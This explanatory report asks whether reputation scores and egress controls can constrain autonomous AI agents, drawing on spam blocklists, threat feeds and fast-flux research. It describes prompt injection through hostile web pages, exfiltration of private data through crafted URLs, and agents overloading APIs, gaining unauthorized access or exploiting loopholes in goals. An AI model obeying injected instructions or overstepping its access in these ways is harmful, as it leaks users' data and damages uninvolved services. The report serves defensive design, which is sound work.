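# Can reputation scores for external services reliably constrain autonomous AI agents?

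## How reputation lists would govern an agent's contacts

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task over many steps and can contact outside services without a person approving each contact. These services include websites, programming interfaces (through which one program requests data or actions from another), tool servers and other agents. A reputation score is a number or label that predicts a service's conduct from its history, its attributes or other people's reports about it. A simple proposal for constraining autonomous agents is to score each service and allow or refuse each connection based on the score.

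Operators of mail servers and company networks have filtered traffic this way for decades. Google DeepMind researchers now recommend it for agents in a paper on "AI agent traps", web content built to manipulate the agents that read it. The paper calls for reputation systems that score domains by their history of hosting malicious content, according to Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps* (2026). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes letting an agent hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work if its own reputation score exceeds a threshold. It distinguishes reputation, which is a public, verifiable record, from trust, which is the private threshold that whoever delegates a task sets for that task. The same record can therefore be good enough for a weather lookup but not for a payment.

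### One request, from lookup to refusal

Suppose an agent that processes invoices finds a link in a supplier's document and tries to open it. The request first goes through egress control, a check outside the model on which outgoing connections the agent's environment may make. The check has to run outside the model because the document may already have misled the model, and outside the agent's individual tools because a rule in one tool covers only calls made through that tool. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) uses a very similar invoice agent to introduce a Microsoft preview of such a control, and frames the problem as "Where can this process send a request?"

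The link contains a domain name, but the connection needs an IP address, the number that locates a machine on the internet. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the address. Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026), in *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, written for the US standards agency NIST, point out that a typical connection cannot begin until this translation finishes. That makes the lookup a convenient place to block a connection.

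Security agencies call a DNS service that filters this way protective DNS. According to *Selecting a Protective DNS Service* (2021), by the US agencies NSA and CISA, the server that answers lookups usually checks both the requested name and the returned IP address against threat intelligence, meaning feeds of names and addresses that others have linked to attacks. If either matches, the server can reply that the name has no address, redirect the request to a page explaining the block, or "sinkhole" the name by returning an answer the defender chose. CISA runs such a service for federal civilian agencies, and its *Protective DNS FAQ* (2024) says each match also sends an alert to the agency that made the lookup.

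Protective DNS can't block traffic sent directly to an IP address, because that traffic never triggers a lookup. NSA and CISA therefore advise against relying on it alone. An agent that writes and runs its own code can make such direct connections, so its egress control has to inspect connections as well as lookups.

The check also needs an identifier to attach the score to, such as an IP address, a domain name, the issuer of a site's security certificate, or an account. The choice matters because each identifier groups different conduct under one score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service that agents query before they use a resource and send a rating to afterwards. Cairn treats the comment pages of two different posts on one site as a single entity, since the post's number does not change how the site behaves,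 but it treats individual records in the medical database PubMed as separate entities. However narrow the identifier, its score stays with it even if control passes to someone who behaves differently.

Cairn is also a good place to see what a score consists of. Each rating s runs from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) and carries a weight w for the strength of the evidence. The system keeps two running totals, α and β, which both start at 1. A rating adds ws to α and w(1 − s) to β, and between ratings both totals decay back towards 1, with a half-life of three days. Three quantities follow:

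- the mean, μ = α / (α + β)
- the confidence, c = n / (n + 3), where n is the evidence left after decay, (α − 1) + (β − 1)
- the reported score, cμ + (1 − c)/2

A service with no ratings scores 0.5 with confidence zero. One rating of 0 at full weight moves the mean to 1/3, but the confidence is only 1/4, so the reported score drops only slightly, to 0.458. Chard and colleagues designed the formula this way so that no single rater, malicious or mistaken, could ruin a service's reputation. Five such ratings in quick succession lower the score to about 0.28. A bad score recovers unless new bad ratings keep arriving, and after three days without any new rating this one is back up to about 0.37.

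Egress control then compares the score with a threshold. In one of their simulations, Chard and colleagues used a hard filter, which sent requests only to agents with a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence of at least 0.2. When requests went to agents at random, the system identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 of 1.00 (F1 combines the share of liars found with the share of accusations that are correct). Under the hard filter, F1 fell to 0.07, because low-rated agents no longer received requests and so the system stopped getting the ratings it needed to identify the liars. This problem affects lists that learn only from the agents they govern, but not lists that get their evidence from elsewhere, as threat feeds do.

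### Known bad, known good and unknown

The threshold doesn't settle how to treat a service with no record, which is probably the most consequential setting. A deny list permits every service except those it names, while an allow list permits only those it names. NIST's *blacklist* entry, which uses the older term for a deny list, covers entities "previously determined to be associated with malicious activity", and its *whitelist* entry covers those known to be benign and approved for use. NIST's *graylist* entry covers entities not yet established as either, which includes most of those on the open web. An agent can contact these under a deny list but not under an allow list. Cairn's hard filter requires a minimum level of confidence, so it behaves like an allow list written by the community of raters.

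Finding no warning about a resource in Cairn is weak evidence that the resource is good, because badly rated resources are harder to find there. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn using task descriptions, the right resource appeared in the top five results for only 34% of queries where that resource had mostly bad ratings, compared with 72% for other resources.

Two rates describe how often a list errs. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of hostile services or messages that it lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of legitimate ones that it blocks. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) writes them as the conditional probabilities Pr(¬A|I) and Pr(A|¬I), where I is an intrusion and A is an alarm. Each rate has its own denominator, and neither gives the chance that a particular block was correct.

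Lists also have a listing delay, the time between an identifier's first hostile use and its appearance on a list. For a deny list in NIST's sense, this delay can hardly be zero, since somebody has to identify the malicious activity first. Until the identifier is listed, its miss rate is 100%, whatever the average across identifiers. Some protective DNS services try to detect hostile domains sooner by scoring their attributes instead of their history. NSA and CISA give the example of names that look machine-generated, which malware often uses. This shortens the delay for hostile domains that fit the pattern, with some risk of flagging legitimate domains that also fit it.

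### Who is harming whom

The cases so far involve a hostile service harming a well-behaved agent, for example through a page with hidden instructions or a tool server that returns corrupted data. Reputation scores suit this danger best because a service's past conduct is evidence of whether it will be hostile. Cairn's scale reserves its lowest score for content that tries to give the visiting agent orders. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps* includes reputation systems in DeepMind's list of defences, alongside source filters, content scanners and output monitors, so even DeepMind, which proposes scoring domains, does not expect the scores to be sufficient on their own.

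The value of reputation lists is less clear when the harm lies in what the agent sends. In a prompt injection, the agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction, which may be to share private information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can itself carry the data. When the agent loads the address, perhaps for an embedded image, the private details appear in the receiving site's logs. OpenAI says a list of trusted sites helps, but many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so an agent can pass a check on the first domain and end up on a different site. OpenAI instead lets the agent fetch an address automatically if an independent index of the public web has already recorded that exact address, since such an address is unlikely to contain one user's secrets. Otherwise, the agent tries a different site or the user sees a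 warning. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the same safeguard as a check on whether information from the conversation would reach a third party. Both descriptions focus more on what the request contains than on the recipient's reputation. OpenAI acknowledges that the guarantee is narrow, since a page that passes the check may still contain misleading or harmful instructions.

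An agent can also damage a service that has done nothing wrong. Tomašev and colleagues list among the threats an agent that overwhelms shared APIs and one that gains unauthorized access. They also note that an agent with no hostile purpose may exploit loopholes in a badly specified goal. In these cases a score for the service is worse than uninformative, because the victim's clean record gets the connection approved. An allow list reduces the number of possible victims but doesn't protect the services on it.

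A score could still help with this danger if it rated the agent rather than the services it contacts. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents with poor records work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, and that an agent lose access immediately if its score falls suddenly. This approach has its own problems. For example, a reliable agent's record could suffer because it faithfully carried out a malicious person's orders.

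### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 10,000 contacts a day, 10 of them with hostile services. Its reputation list blocks 65% of the hostile contacts and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. On an average day, the list stops 6.5 hostile contacts, lets 3.5 through, and blocks about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate contacts. About 6% of its roughly 106 blocks are therefore correct.

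The result surprises most people who meet it for the first time, since a false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. But legitimate contacts outnumber hostile ones by 999 to 1, and a small share of a huge number swamps a large share of a tiny one. Varying the two rates shows which of them matters more for the share of correct blocks:

| Hostile contacts caught | Legitimate contacts blocked | Hostile let through per day | Legitimate blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
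|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1% | 3.5 | 100 | 6% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 9% |
| 65% | 0.1% | 3.5 | 10 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10 | 50% |

Cutting false alarms tenfold changes the last column a great deal, but a much better catch rate hardly changes it. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that watches computer logs for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them traces of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate is.

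How well the example applies to an agent depends on what share of its contacts are hostile, which will vary widely between agents. In Cairn's trial on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, a model acting as judge flagged 18 of 14,966 comments (about 0.12%) as attempted prompt injections. That rate is close to the example's invented 0.1%, but it comes from one judge on one platform and counts comments rather than connections.

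A block on an agent's connection can take effect without human review, and a wrongful block can make the agent's work fail. If a task needs 20 legitimate contacts and each has a 1% chance of being wrongly blocked, nearly one task in five will run into at least one wrongful block. The operator could send doubtful cases to a person instead, but Axelsson worried that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore them all. OpenAI similarly warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through without thinking.

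The other error, missing hostile attempts, becomes more likely as attempts are repeated. Suppose the list improves until it catches 99% of hostile attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting past. The list would then have a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of stopping all of 10 attempts. For 100 attempts, the chance falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one would succeed more often than not. At the original catch rate of 65%, the list would stop all of 10 attempts only about 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance of stopping all of 100, it would have to catch about 99.9% of them.

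The 37% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is probably false. A deny list returns the same result for an identifier until somebody updates it. If an attacker makes all 100 attempts from a single domain, and there is a 99% chance that the list contains that domain, the chance of stopping them all is 99% rather than 37%. But an attacker who can observe refusals or read a published list has good reason to use identifiers that are missing from it, and the catch rate against those may be close to zero. Attempts made during the listing delay all get through. Agents that share a list also share its gaps, so one unlisted service can reach all of them on the same day. The 37% illustrates how risk accumulates with repeated exposure, and real attackers could do better or worse.

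### What "reliably" has to mean

A catch rate alone is therefore a poor guide to harm, because it counts contacts, and a single miss can do no harm or a great deal. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments between agents, warns that an agent that turns a reputation score directly into a decision to pay may put an arbitrarily large sum at risk, because nothing in the score limits the loss. Tomašev and colleagues would permit access based on a score only where stakes are low and actions are reversible. For health care or critical infrastructure, they want permissions that last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate.

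Early measurements of the catch rate are also likely to be too high, because attackers who have not yet encountered a list have had no reason to avoid it. OpenAI expects adversaries to keep adapting as agents become more capable, and they would probably adapt to reputation scores too.

A reliable list should therefore be judged by how much harm still passes once adversaries have adapted and how much work it blocks. *A Survey on Security Metrics* similarly counts both the damage from missed attacks and the expense of running the detector. Both measures are needed because a list could let no harm through by refusing every connection, or block no work by refusing none. Imam's invoice agent needs only two destinations, so its list can block the rest of the internet without disrupting its work. An agent asked to research an unfamiliar subject cannot name its destinations in advance, so choosing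 a threshold for it means trading off harm against usefulness.

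## Spam blocklists: scoring the addresses that send mail

Mail administrators have used reputation to refuse connections since 1997, when the first public DNS-based blocklist appeared. According to Lewis and Sergeant's *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (2012), that list named machines at fixed addresses that sent spam, and so many administrators adopted it that spammers began sending through other people's machines, such as badly secured mail servers that would relay anyone's messages. Other operators then started lists of those machines, and by 2012 more than 700 public lists were running. Spam filtering has therefore long tested reputation lists against people trying to get around them.

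### From spamtrap to refusal

Much of the evidence behind a blocklist comes from spamtraps, which are mailboxes that nobody uses. Spammers' programs collect their addresses from web pages, but ordinary people have no reason to write to them. A message to a spamtrap is therefore almost certainly spam, and the blocklist's operator lists any IP address that sends mail to more than a set number of traps. Operators also act on reports from network administrators.

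A mail server checks the blocklist with an ordinary DNS lookup. When a machine tries to send it a message, the server reverses the order of the four numbers in that machine's IP address, appends the blocklist's domain name and looks up the result. If the address is listed, the reply is a placeholder such as 127.0.0.2, whose last number can indicate a particular sublist. Otherwise, the reply is that no such name exists. The server can do this before it accepts the message, and the lookup takes far less work than reading the contents. It can then refuse the connection or count the listing as one factor among several.

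Listings have to end because IP addresses often pass from one machine to another. *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting* (Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala, 2007) reports that listings last from 30 minutes to more than a year. Lewis and Sergeant recommend short listings on automated lists, since a list that detects spam quickly will soon relist an address that resumes spamming. For the same reason, some operators remove any address on request without asking questions. Lewis and Sergeant want every operator to answer removal requests within two days, and within seven at the latest.

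### Four blocklists on an academic network

Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian (*Shades of Grey*, 2008) tested four widely used lists (NJABL, SORBS, SpamCop and Spamhaus) on an academic network of more than 7,000 machines. For about 10 days in June 2008, they monitored the mail crossing the network's gateway and looked up the senders. The network received 1,074,508 messages in that time, about 80% of them spam.

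They needed a yardstick to tell which messages were spam, and chose SpamAssassin, an open-source filter. It runs many tests on a message, adds up the points and calls the message spam if the total passes a threshold, normally 5. On four mailboxes that people had sorted by hand, SpamAssassin wrongly flagged at most 0.6% of the legitimate mail and missed 4% to 6% of the spam. Measured against it, the four lists performed as follows:

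| Blocklist | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 98.4% | 0.2% |
| SORBS | 64.8% | 9.5% |
| Spamhaus | 36.3% | 0.6% |
| SpamCop | 34.9% | 2.3% |

The false-alarm rates are less certain than the miss rates. Spam was so common that, if SpamAssassin missed 5% of it across the network, about a fifth of the mail it passed as legitimate was really spam. A blocklist's correct flag on one of those messages would have counted as a false alarm. Sinha and colleagues looked for this effect by checking whether different lists produced the same supposed false alarms. They rarely did, which suggests that most of the errors were real. Even so, raising SpamAssassin's threshold from 5 to 5.5 increases Spamhaus's false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 4.0% but barely changes the miss rates.

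Six of the legitimate senders on SORBS's list were Google mail servers. Sinha and colleagues could not establish why, but they noticed that Gmail's web interface left the user's IP address out of each message, while Yahoo's and AOL's included it. An operator who wanted to block one abusive Gmail user might have had to list the whole server. Ten machines sent 80% of the legitimate mail on this network, so wrongly listing one of them could block a great deal of it. Correctly listing a spam source stopped very little spam, since even the ten busiest sources together sent less than 10% of it.

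The problem persisted about fifteen years after SORBS listed Google. In a support notice titled *Problem*, WebTitan told customers that many Microsoft 365 mail servers were on SpamCop's list. It said they could either stop using SpamCop or exempt the whole range of some 65,000 addresses from the check.

Most of the mail was spam, so about 94% of the messages SORBS flagged were spam, even though the list looks unusable on these figures. For Spamhaus the share was 99.8%. The same error rates would give a very different result for an agent with few hostile contacts. The hypothetical agent described earlier makes 10,000 contacts a day, 10 of them hostile. A list with Spamhaus's rates would block about 6 hostile contacts and 60 legitimate ones, so only about 10% of its blocks would be correct.

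### Combining lists

An administrator can catch more spam by combining several lists, but will also block more legitimate mail. About 21% of the spam in Sinha's test came from addresses on none of the three larger lists, compared with 35% for the best single list. The overlaps that Sinha and colleagues report imply that a server blocking addresses on any of the three lists would have refused about 11% of legitimate mail.

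Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, studied the question on a larger scale. They collected 47 public and private feeds of hostile IP addresses between December 2017 and July 2018. Some feeds covered spam, while others covered addresses that guessed passwords, distributed malware or scanned the internet for weaknesses. Li and colleagues defined six measures for comparing them:

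- volume, the number of addresses in a feed
- differential contribution, the share of feed A that is missing from feed B, or |A \ B| / |A|
- exclusive contribution, the share of a feed that appears in no other feed
- latency, the time from an address's first appearance in any feed to its appearance in this one
- accuracy, the share of a feed's entries that belong in it
- coverage, the share of all the addresses that belong in a feed that it actually contains

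In four of the six categories, including spam, more than 97% of addresses appeared in only one feed. This could mean that each feed covers a different part of the problem well, or that they all cover only a small part of it. To find out, Li and colleagues needed an independent count of hostile addresses, which exists for almost no kind of attack other than scanning. A research network in San Diego monitors more than 16 million mostly unused addresses, and scanners that sweep the internet will usually hit some of them. Over three months, the network recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together contained 1.7% of them.

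Many of those 20.7 million addresses did very little scanning, so the 1.7% probably understates how much scanning traffic the feeds could stop. But the feeds still listed only about 10% of the scanners that had probed more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day. Most scanning feeds also took a median of one to three days to list an address after the research network first detected it, and one took almost nine.

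Accuracy was also hard to measure without an independent count, so Li and colleagues looked for entries that were plainly wrong or would cause serious disruption. They found addresses belonging to consistently popular websites in 21 of the 47 feeds. The sites included GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. A coding agent could have lost access to GitHub if its egress control relied on a feed that listed GitHub's addresses.

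Paying more does not obviously improve coverage. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial threat intelligence vendors and found almost no overlap between their feeds, or between them and four large open feeds. Even for the 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped on average, and these reached one vendor's feed about a month after the other's. In 14 interviews, security professionals who bought such feeds seemed less worried about coverage than about saving their analysts' time. That priority is reasonable when an analyst reads the feed, but an egress control that blocks connections automatically needs the coverage.

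### Staying below the threshold

Coverage is poor partly because senders learned how lists work. A list counts what each address does, so a spammer with thousands of addresses can keep every one below the threshold. Botnets, large groups of compromised machines under one controller, made this easy. Ramachandran and colleagues describe a "low and slow" pattern in which each machine sends only a few messages to any one domain, though the total is enormous.

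The senders that escaped every list in Sinha's test fit this description. Of the 67,442 outside the network, only 100 sent 20 or more messages to it. About 80% appeared for a single second (90% in the paper's introduction), so they had finished before anyone could list them. Spammers also kept bringing in new addresses. In mail to 115 domains in March 2007, Ramachandran and colleagues found that about 10% of the spamming addresses on a given day had never appeared in their data before. Most addresses that Spamhaus eventually listed had been free to send for about two weeks before they were listed. Fast-flux networks similarly rotate the addresses behind a website.

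Some spammers seem to have checked the blocklists. West, Aviv and colleagues (2010), in *Spam Mitigation using Spatio-Temporal Reputations from Blacklist History*, followed one address that Spamhaus listed twice in a few weeks. In that period it sent 150 spam messages to the University of Pennsylvania, all while it was off the list. West and colleagues think its controller was probably checking the list to see when the address wasn't on it.

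The other adaptation was to send spam through machines that had good reputations because they mostly sent legitimate mail. *Detecting Gray in Black and White* (Rossow, Czerwinski et al., 2010) describes malware that stole passwords for legitimate mail servers and malware that opened accounts with free mail providers. Rossow and colleagues compared a large anti-spam company's allow list with four blocklists over 20 days in August 2009. On an average day, 750 of the allow list's 11,936 addresses (6.3%) were also on at least one blocklist.

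Most of these conflicts came from a Spamhaus list that covers whole ranges of home users' addresses, so a conflict didn't necessarily mean that the address had sent spam. Rossow and colleagues tried to sort the disputed addresses automatically, partly by whether their names looked like those of mail servers or home connections. They concluded that doing this reasonably required an expert who knew the senders. No single score is correct for a provider that sends both spam and legitimate mail.

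### Other filters behind the list

Defenders responded by adding other checks behind the blocklists and by getting more information from the lists themselves, as West and colleagues did. A blocklist drops an address when its listing expires, but 26% of the addresses dropped from the Spamhaus lists were listed again within 10 days. West and colleagues therefore kept the expired listings and reduced their weight over time. In their system, a current listing adds 1 to an address's penalty, and an expired one from Spamhaus's automated list adds 2^(−t/10), where t is the number of days since it expired. Such a listing counts for half as much after 10 days and a quarter as much after 20.

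They also calculated a penalty for the surrounding block of 768 addresses and another for the whole network the address belonged to, dividing each by the group's size. A classifier, retrained every four days, combined the three penalties into a verdict. This gives a new address a score based on its neighbours, which is one way to handle services with no record. However, a well-behaved newcomer in a bad neighbourhood starts with a bad score.

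West and colleagues tested the system on mail that reached the University of Pennsylvania's engineering servers between August and December 2009, using a commercial filter's verdicts to determine which messages were spam. Spamhaus's lists alone caught 91.0% of the spam, with a false-alarm rate of 0.74%. With its false-alarm rate set to 0.5%, the new system caught between 20% and 50% of the spam the lists had missed, depending on the period. On average it caught 25.7% of the missed spam, which raised the total caught to about 93%. Leaving addresses on the list for five more days would have added less than 0.05%.

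The same operator's lists had caught only 64% of the spam in Sinha's test a year earlier. The two studies used different measures, but the gap also suggests that a catch rate depends heavily on what mail a network receives. Whoever runs an agent would have to test a list on that agent's own traffic to know how well it will protect the agent.

Sender authentication addresses a different weakness of email, that anyone can write any address on the "From" line. It has three main parts. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature that the receiver can check against a key published in the DNS. DMARC ties these checks to the domain the reader sees and lets the owner specify how receivers should handle mail that fails. Together they make a domain name a better identifier for a reputation score, because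 spammers can no longer easily use someone else's domain, but a message that passes the checks can still be harmful.

Two messages from a 2026 test illustrate the limits of sender reputation (Răileanu and Luca, 2026, *VBSpam email security comparative review*). The first was a phishing message (one that impersonates a trusted party to steal information) that an attacker sent through Jira, a widely used ticketing service. It carried a valid signature from Jira's owner, Atlassian, and arrived through Amazon's mail service, with the hostile link in the text of the ticket. Răileanu and Luca say it could get past filters that rely heavily on the sender's reputation. The second message came from a Microsoft 365 business account that an attacker had probably taken over. It passed all three authentication checks, and its link was inside an attached Word document.

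Most current products handle even this sort of mail well. Virus Bulletin, where Răileanu and Luca work, ran 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through 11 filters over 16 days in May 2026. Nine of the filters caught between 99.4% and 99.99% of the spam and flagged none of the legitimate messages. Zero errors in 1,177 messages is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.25%. The open-source filter Rspamd caught only 68% of the spam and flagged 3.3% of the legitimate mail. Its commercial version caught 93% of the spam.

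Results also vary between rounds. One product caught 92.8% in the March round of Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) and 99.9% in May.

These figures are for complete filters, which can examine a message's content as well as its sender, so they are weak evidence about blocklists alone. Miller (2022), in *Are you using the most effective Spamhaus DNS Blocklist service?*, gives figures that come closer, citing Virus Bulletin results of 99.54% for one of the two services that carry the Spamhaus name and 72.22% for the other. Miller was writing for Spamhaus's commercial arm to persuade readers to choose the better service, but the gap is large enough to matter, about the same as that between a good filter and a poor one.

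### When the list's operator fails

A mail server that obeys a blocklist depends on the list's operator. Lewis and Sergeant report that some operators listed people who had insulted them. Others demanded a fee or a donation to remove an address, which Lewis and Sergeant compare to a protection racket. One operator listed every address on the internet, so any server using the list would have rejected all incoming mail. Several others did the same on purpose when they shut down their lists, to make administrators stop querying them.

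An operator can also cause this by accident. On 31 January 2021 the monitoring service HetrixTools (2021) noticed that SpamCop was reporting every address as listed. SpamCop's owner, Cisco, had let the list's domain name expire. According to TechRadar's *Cisco antispam tool blocks thousands of emails following domain registration blunder*, the name then led to a domain-parking company, whose servers answered every lookup with an IP address. Many mail servers treat any such answer as a listing, so they blocked the mail. Cisco renewed the name, and the list was working again the next day. Lewis and Sergeant had warned about this failure nine years earlier.

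SORBS failed in the opposite way, leaving mail servers that still rely on it with no warnings about any sender. Its owner, Proofpoint, shut it down on 5 June 2024. A company statement in *Status of dnsbl.sorbs.net* cited "various factors impacting the service's sustainability" but did not name them. Techzine's *Proofpoint discontinues anti-spam service SORBS* reports that SORBS had apparently become too difficult to maintain and that all 18 of its lists are now empty.

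heise online's *Blocked out* reports that mail administrators also feared spammers would get hold of the SORBS domain. A new owner could block anyone's mail at every server still set to use SORBS.

An egress control for agents could fail in both of these ways. If it allows requests when a list doesn't respond, a dead list lets everything through, but if it refuses them, the agent stops working. A simple test used for mail blocklists would help. By convention, a working blocklist always lists 127.0.0.2 and never lists 127.0.0.1, so a server that regularly checks both can detect an empty list or one that blocks the whole internet. Lewis and Sergeant recommended such checks but found that users did not monitor their lists well.

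### Why mail can afford its misses

A blocklist that misses a third of the spam is still useful to a mail server, because its main purpose is to reduce the work for the slower filters behind it, which can read the messages that get through. Each lookup takes very little computation. Rossow and colleagues counted about 18 million lookups a day at one copy of one list.

A malicious message that passes every filter usually does no harm until a person opens it and acts on it, and the mail provider can remove it before then. Microsoft (2026) calls removal after delivery "a critical backstop" and credits its own product with 96% of the malicious messages that filters removed from inboxes between February and April 2026. That figure compares Microsoft with other vendors and excludes malicious messages that nobody removed.

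An agent has less protection than an email user when a reputation score misses a threat. A mail provider can delete a harmful email after it reaches the inbox, but an agent may read a hostile page and act on it within seconds. If the agent holds credentials, such as passwords or access keys, it can do serious damage in that time, including sending them to an attacker's server, where its operator can't delete them.

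Some missed spam can do serious harm, however. About 11% of the spam in the May 2026 test contained a link to a phishing or malware site, and a single successful message of this kind can cost a company a great deal. Seven of the 11 filters caught more than 99.9% of all spam, roughly the rate that an agent's list would need for a 90% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attempts. But those filters could inspect the whole message before delivering it, while an egress control that only looks up a domain name has to allow or block a request before there is any page to inspect.

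Spammers usually need to send huge numbers of messages because few recipients respond, so a blocklist that stops two thirds of those messages seriously hurts their business. But someone who wants an agent's credentials may need only one visit from one agent. Spamtraps work because spammers write to every address they can find, but a hostile page made for a single company's agent might never encounter a trap.

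## Fast-flux networks: addresses that change faster than lists

By 2007 criminals were using botnets to protect websites as well as to send spam. Their technique, fast flux, rapidly changes the IP addresses behind a domain name, so blocking any one address achieves little. If an egress control scored only addresses, a hostile site could have a new, unscored address each time an agent returned to it.

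### How a name outlives its addresses

A small website usually has one address, and the server at that address holds the pages. In a fast-flux network, the domain name leads to a changing set of compromised machines that hold none of the pages but relay each visitor's request to a hidden server and pass back the reply. *Measuring and Detecting Fast-Flux Service Networks* (Holz, Gorecki and colleagues, 2008) gives an example from a spam email of July 2007. The first lookup of the advertised domain returned five addresses, in the United States, Germany and Portugal. A second lookup ten minutes later returned five different ones. If a defender blocks one machine, visitors still reach the site through the others.

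Every DNS answer has a record lifetime, which is how long other computers may reuse the answer before asking again. Fast-flux domains usually have short record lifetimes. A typical fast-flux domain may change its address every 3 to 5 minutes, according to CISA's *Fast Flux*, a joint advisory by six government agencies.

The advisory calls this arrangement single flux. In double flux, the name servers that answer lookups for the domain also change frequently, so blocking one of them doesn't cut off the site either.

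### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose an identifier's hostile use is spread evenly over a lifetime L, and the listing delay is D. The list blocks nothing during the delay, so the share of that use it can cover is at most

max(0, 1 − D/L)

The true share will be lower if some users of the list are slow to fetch updates.

If an attacker uses an address for 5 minutes and the list has a delay of 60 minutes, the formula gives 1 − 60/5, or −11, so the coverage is zero. The attacker stopped using the address 55 minutes before the list added it. To cover 90% of its use, the list would have to add it within 30 seconds. If a domain is in use for 10 days and the delay is one day, the coverage is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. The same website could have zero coverage when scored by its address and 90% when scored by its domain name.

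Assuming that visits are spread evenly over a domain's life probably makes domain lists look more effective than they are. According to CISA's advisory, most malicious activity by fast-flux domains happens within a few days of their first use. If half the visits to the ten-day domain came on its first day, a list with the one-day delay would miss half of them.

A five-minute lifetime may be too pessimistic for addresses, because a compromised machine can rejoin the rotation. Holz and colleagues looked up 33 fast-flux domains every five minutes for seven weeks in the summer of 2007 and found 18,214 different addresses. About 358,000 lookups succeeded, and each must have returned at least one address, so each address appeared at least about 20 times on average. Some of those appearances were the same answer seen twice, and a few machines that stayed in use for a long time may account for many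 of the rest. Still, a list that included those machines early would have blocked them when they reappeared. CISA describes each address as out of use by the time anyone blocks it, which looks too strong for the networks of 2007.

### The first measurements

The Honeynet Project, which studies attackers by letting them infect decoy machines, published a detailed account of fast flux in July 2007. According to Dark Reading's *Attackers Hide in Fast Flux* (2007), the groups behind the Storm and Warezov malware families had moved to fast flux in the preceding months. Some networks rotated their machines as often as every three minutes. Adam O'Donnell of the security company Cloudmark told Dark Reading that the purpose was to make blocklists of IP addresses useless.

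Holz and colleagues then measured how common the technique was. They took 22,264 messages that spamtraps had collected in August 2007, extracted 7,389 domain names and looked each one up twice. By their test, 2,197 of the names (29.7%) used fast flux. An earlier study of spam from November 2006 had reported no fast-flux networks, although it may have failed to recognise some.

The 29.7% is a share of full names, and spammers often put different prefixes in front of one registered domain. When Holz and colleagues ignored the prefixes, the 2,197 fast-flux names came down to 563 registered domains. They did not publish the matching figure for the other names, so the share of registered domains that used fast flux could have been higher or lower than 29.7%.

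The networks behind these names could be large. A single domain that distributed the Storm malware resolved to more than 50,000 addresses in four weeks. The networks were also less reliable than ordinary hosting, with about 4% of lookups for the 33 domains failing, compared with 0.01% for 16 popular legitimate sites.

### Telling fast flux from ordinary hosting

A defender could try to detect the rotation and block the name, but legitimate sites rotate addresses too. A content delivery network keeps copies of a site on servers around the world and directs each visitor to a nearby one, so its answers also vary and have short record lifetimes. Many large sites also spread visitors across several of their own servers. Holz and colleagues found that almost a third of the 500 most popular sites returned more than one address. *Fast Flux Service Network Detection via Data Mining on Passive DNS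 Traffic* (2018) identifies these two practices as the typical causes of false alarms in fast-flux detectors.

Holz and colleagues looked for a difference that attackers would find hard to hide. A content delivery network chooses where to put its servers, but a botnet's controller has to use whichever machines the malware happened to infect. Those machines are scattered across many internet providers. The resulting score uses a, the number of different addresses that repeated lookups return, and n, the number of separately run networks those addresses belong to:

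f = 1.32a + 18.54n

A domain counts as fast flux if its score f exceeds 142.38. Ten addresses in seven networks score 143.0, just over the threshold, while ten addresses in a single company's network score 31.7. Holz and colleagues left out record lifetimes because content delivery networks also need short ones.

In tests on 128 fast-flux domains and 5,803 legitimate ones, the score was right 99.98% of the time. But a person had already verified the fast-flux domains, so they may have been easier to recognise than most. Holz and colleagues expected attackers to imitate content delivery networks and recommended adjusting the score's weights periodically.

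Their method needs only two lookups, but somebody has to suspect the domain first. Other detectors monitor a network's DNS traffic until a pattern emerges. *PASSVM* (2020) criticises earlier detectors of this kind for frequent false alarms and for needing up to five days of monitoring. By the formula above, a five-day delay limits coverage of a ten-day domain to 50%. The best result that *Fast Flux Service Network Detection via Data Mining on Passive DNS Traffic* cites is a 94.44% detection rate with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. Such a low false-alarm rate would suit an agent with few hostile contacts, but the system needed a history for every domain it classified, and new domains have none.

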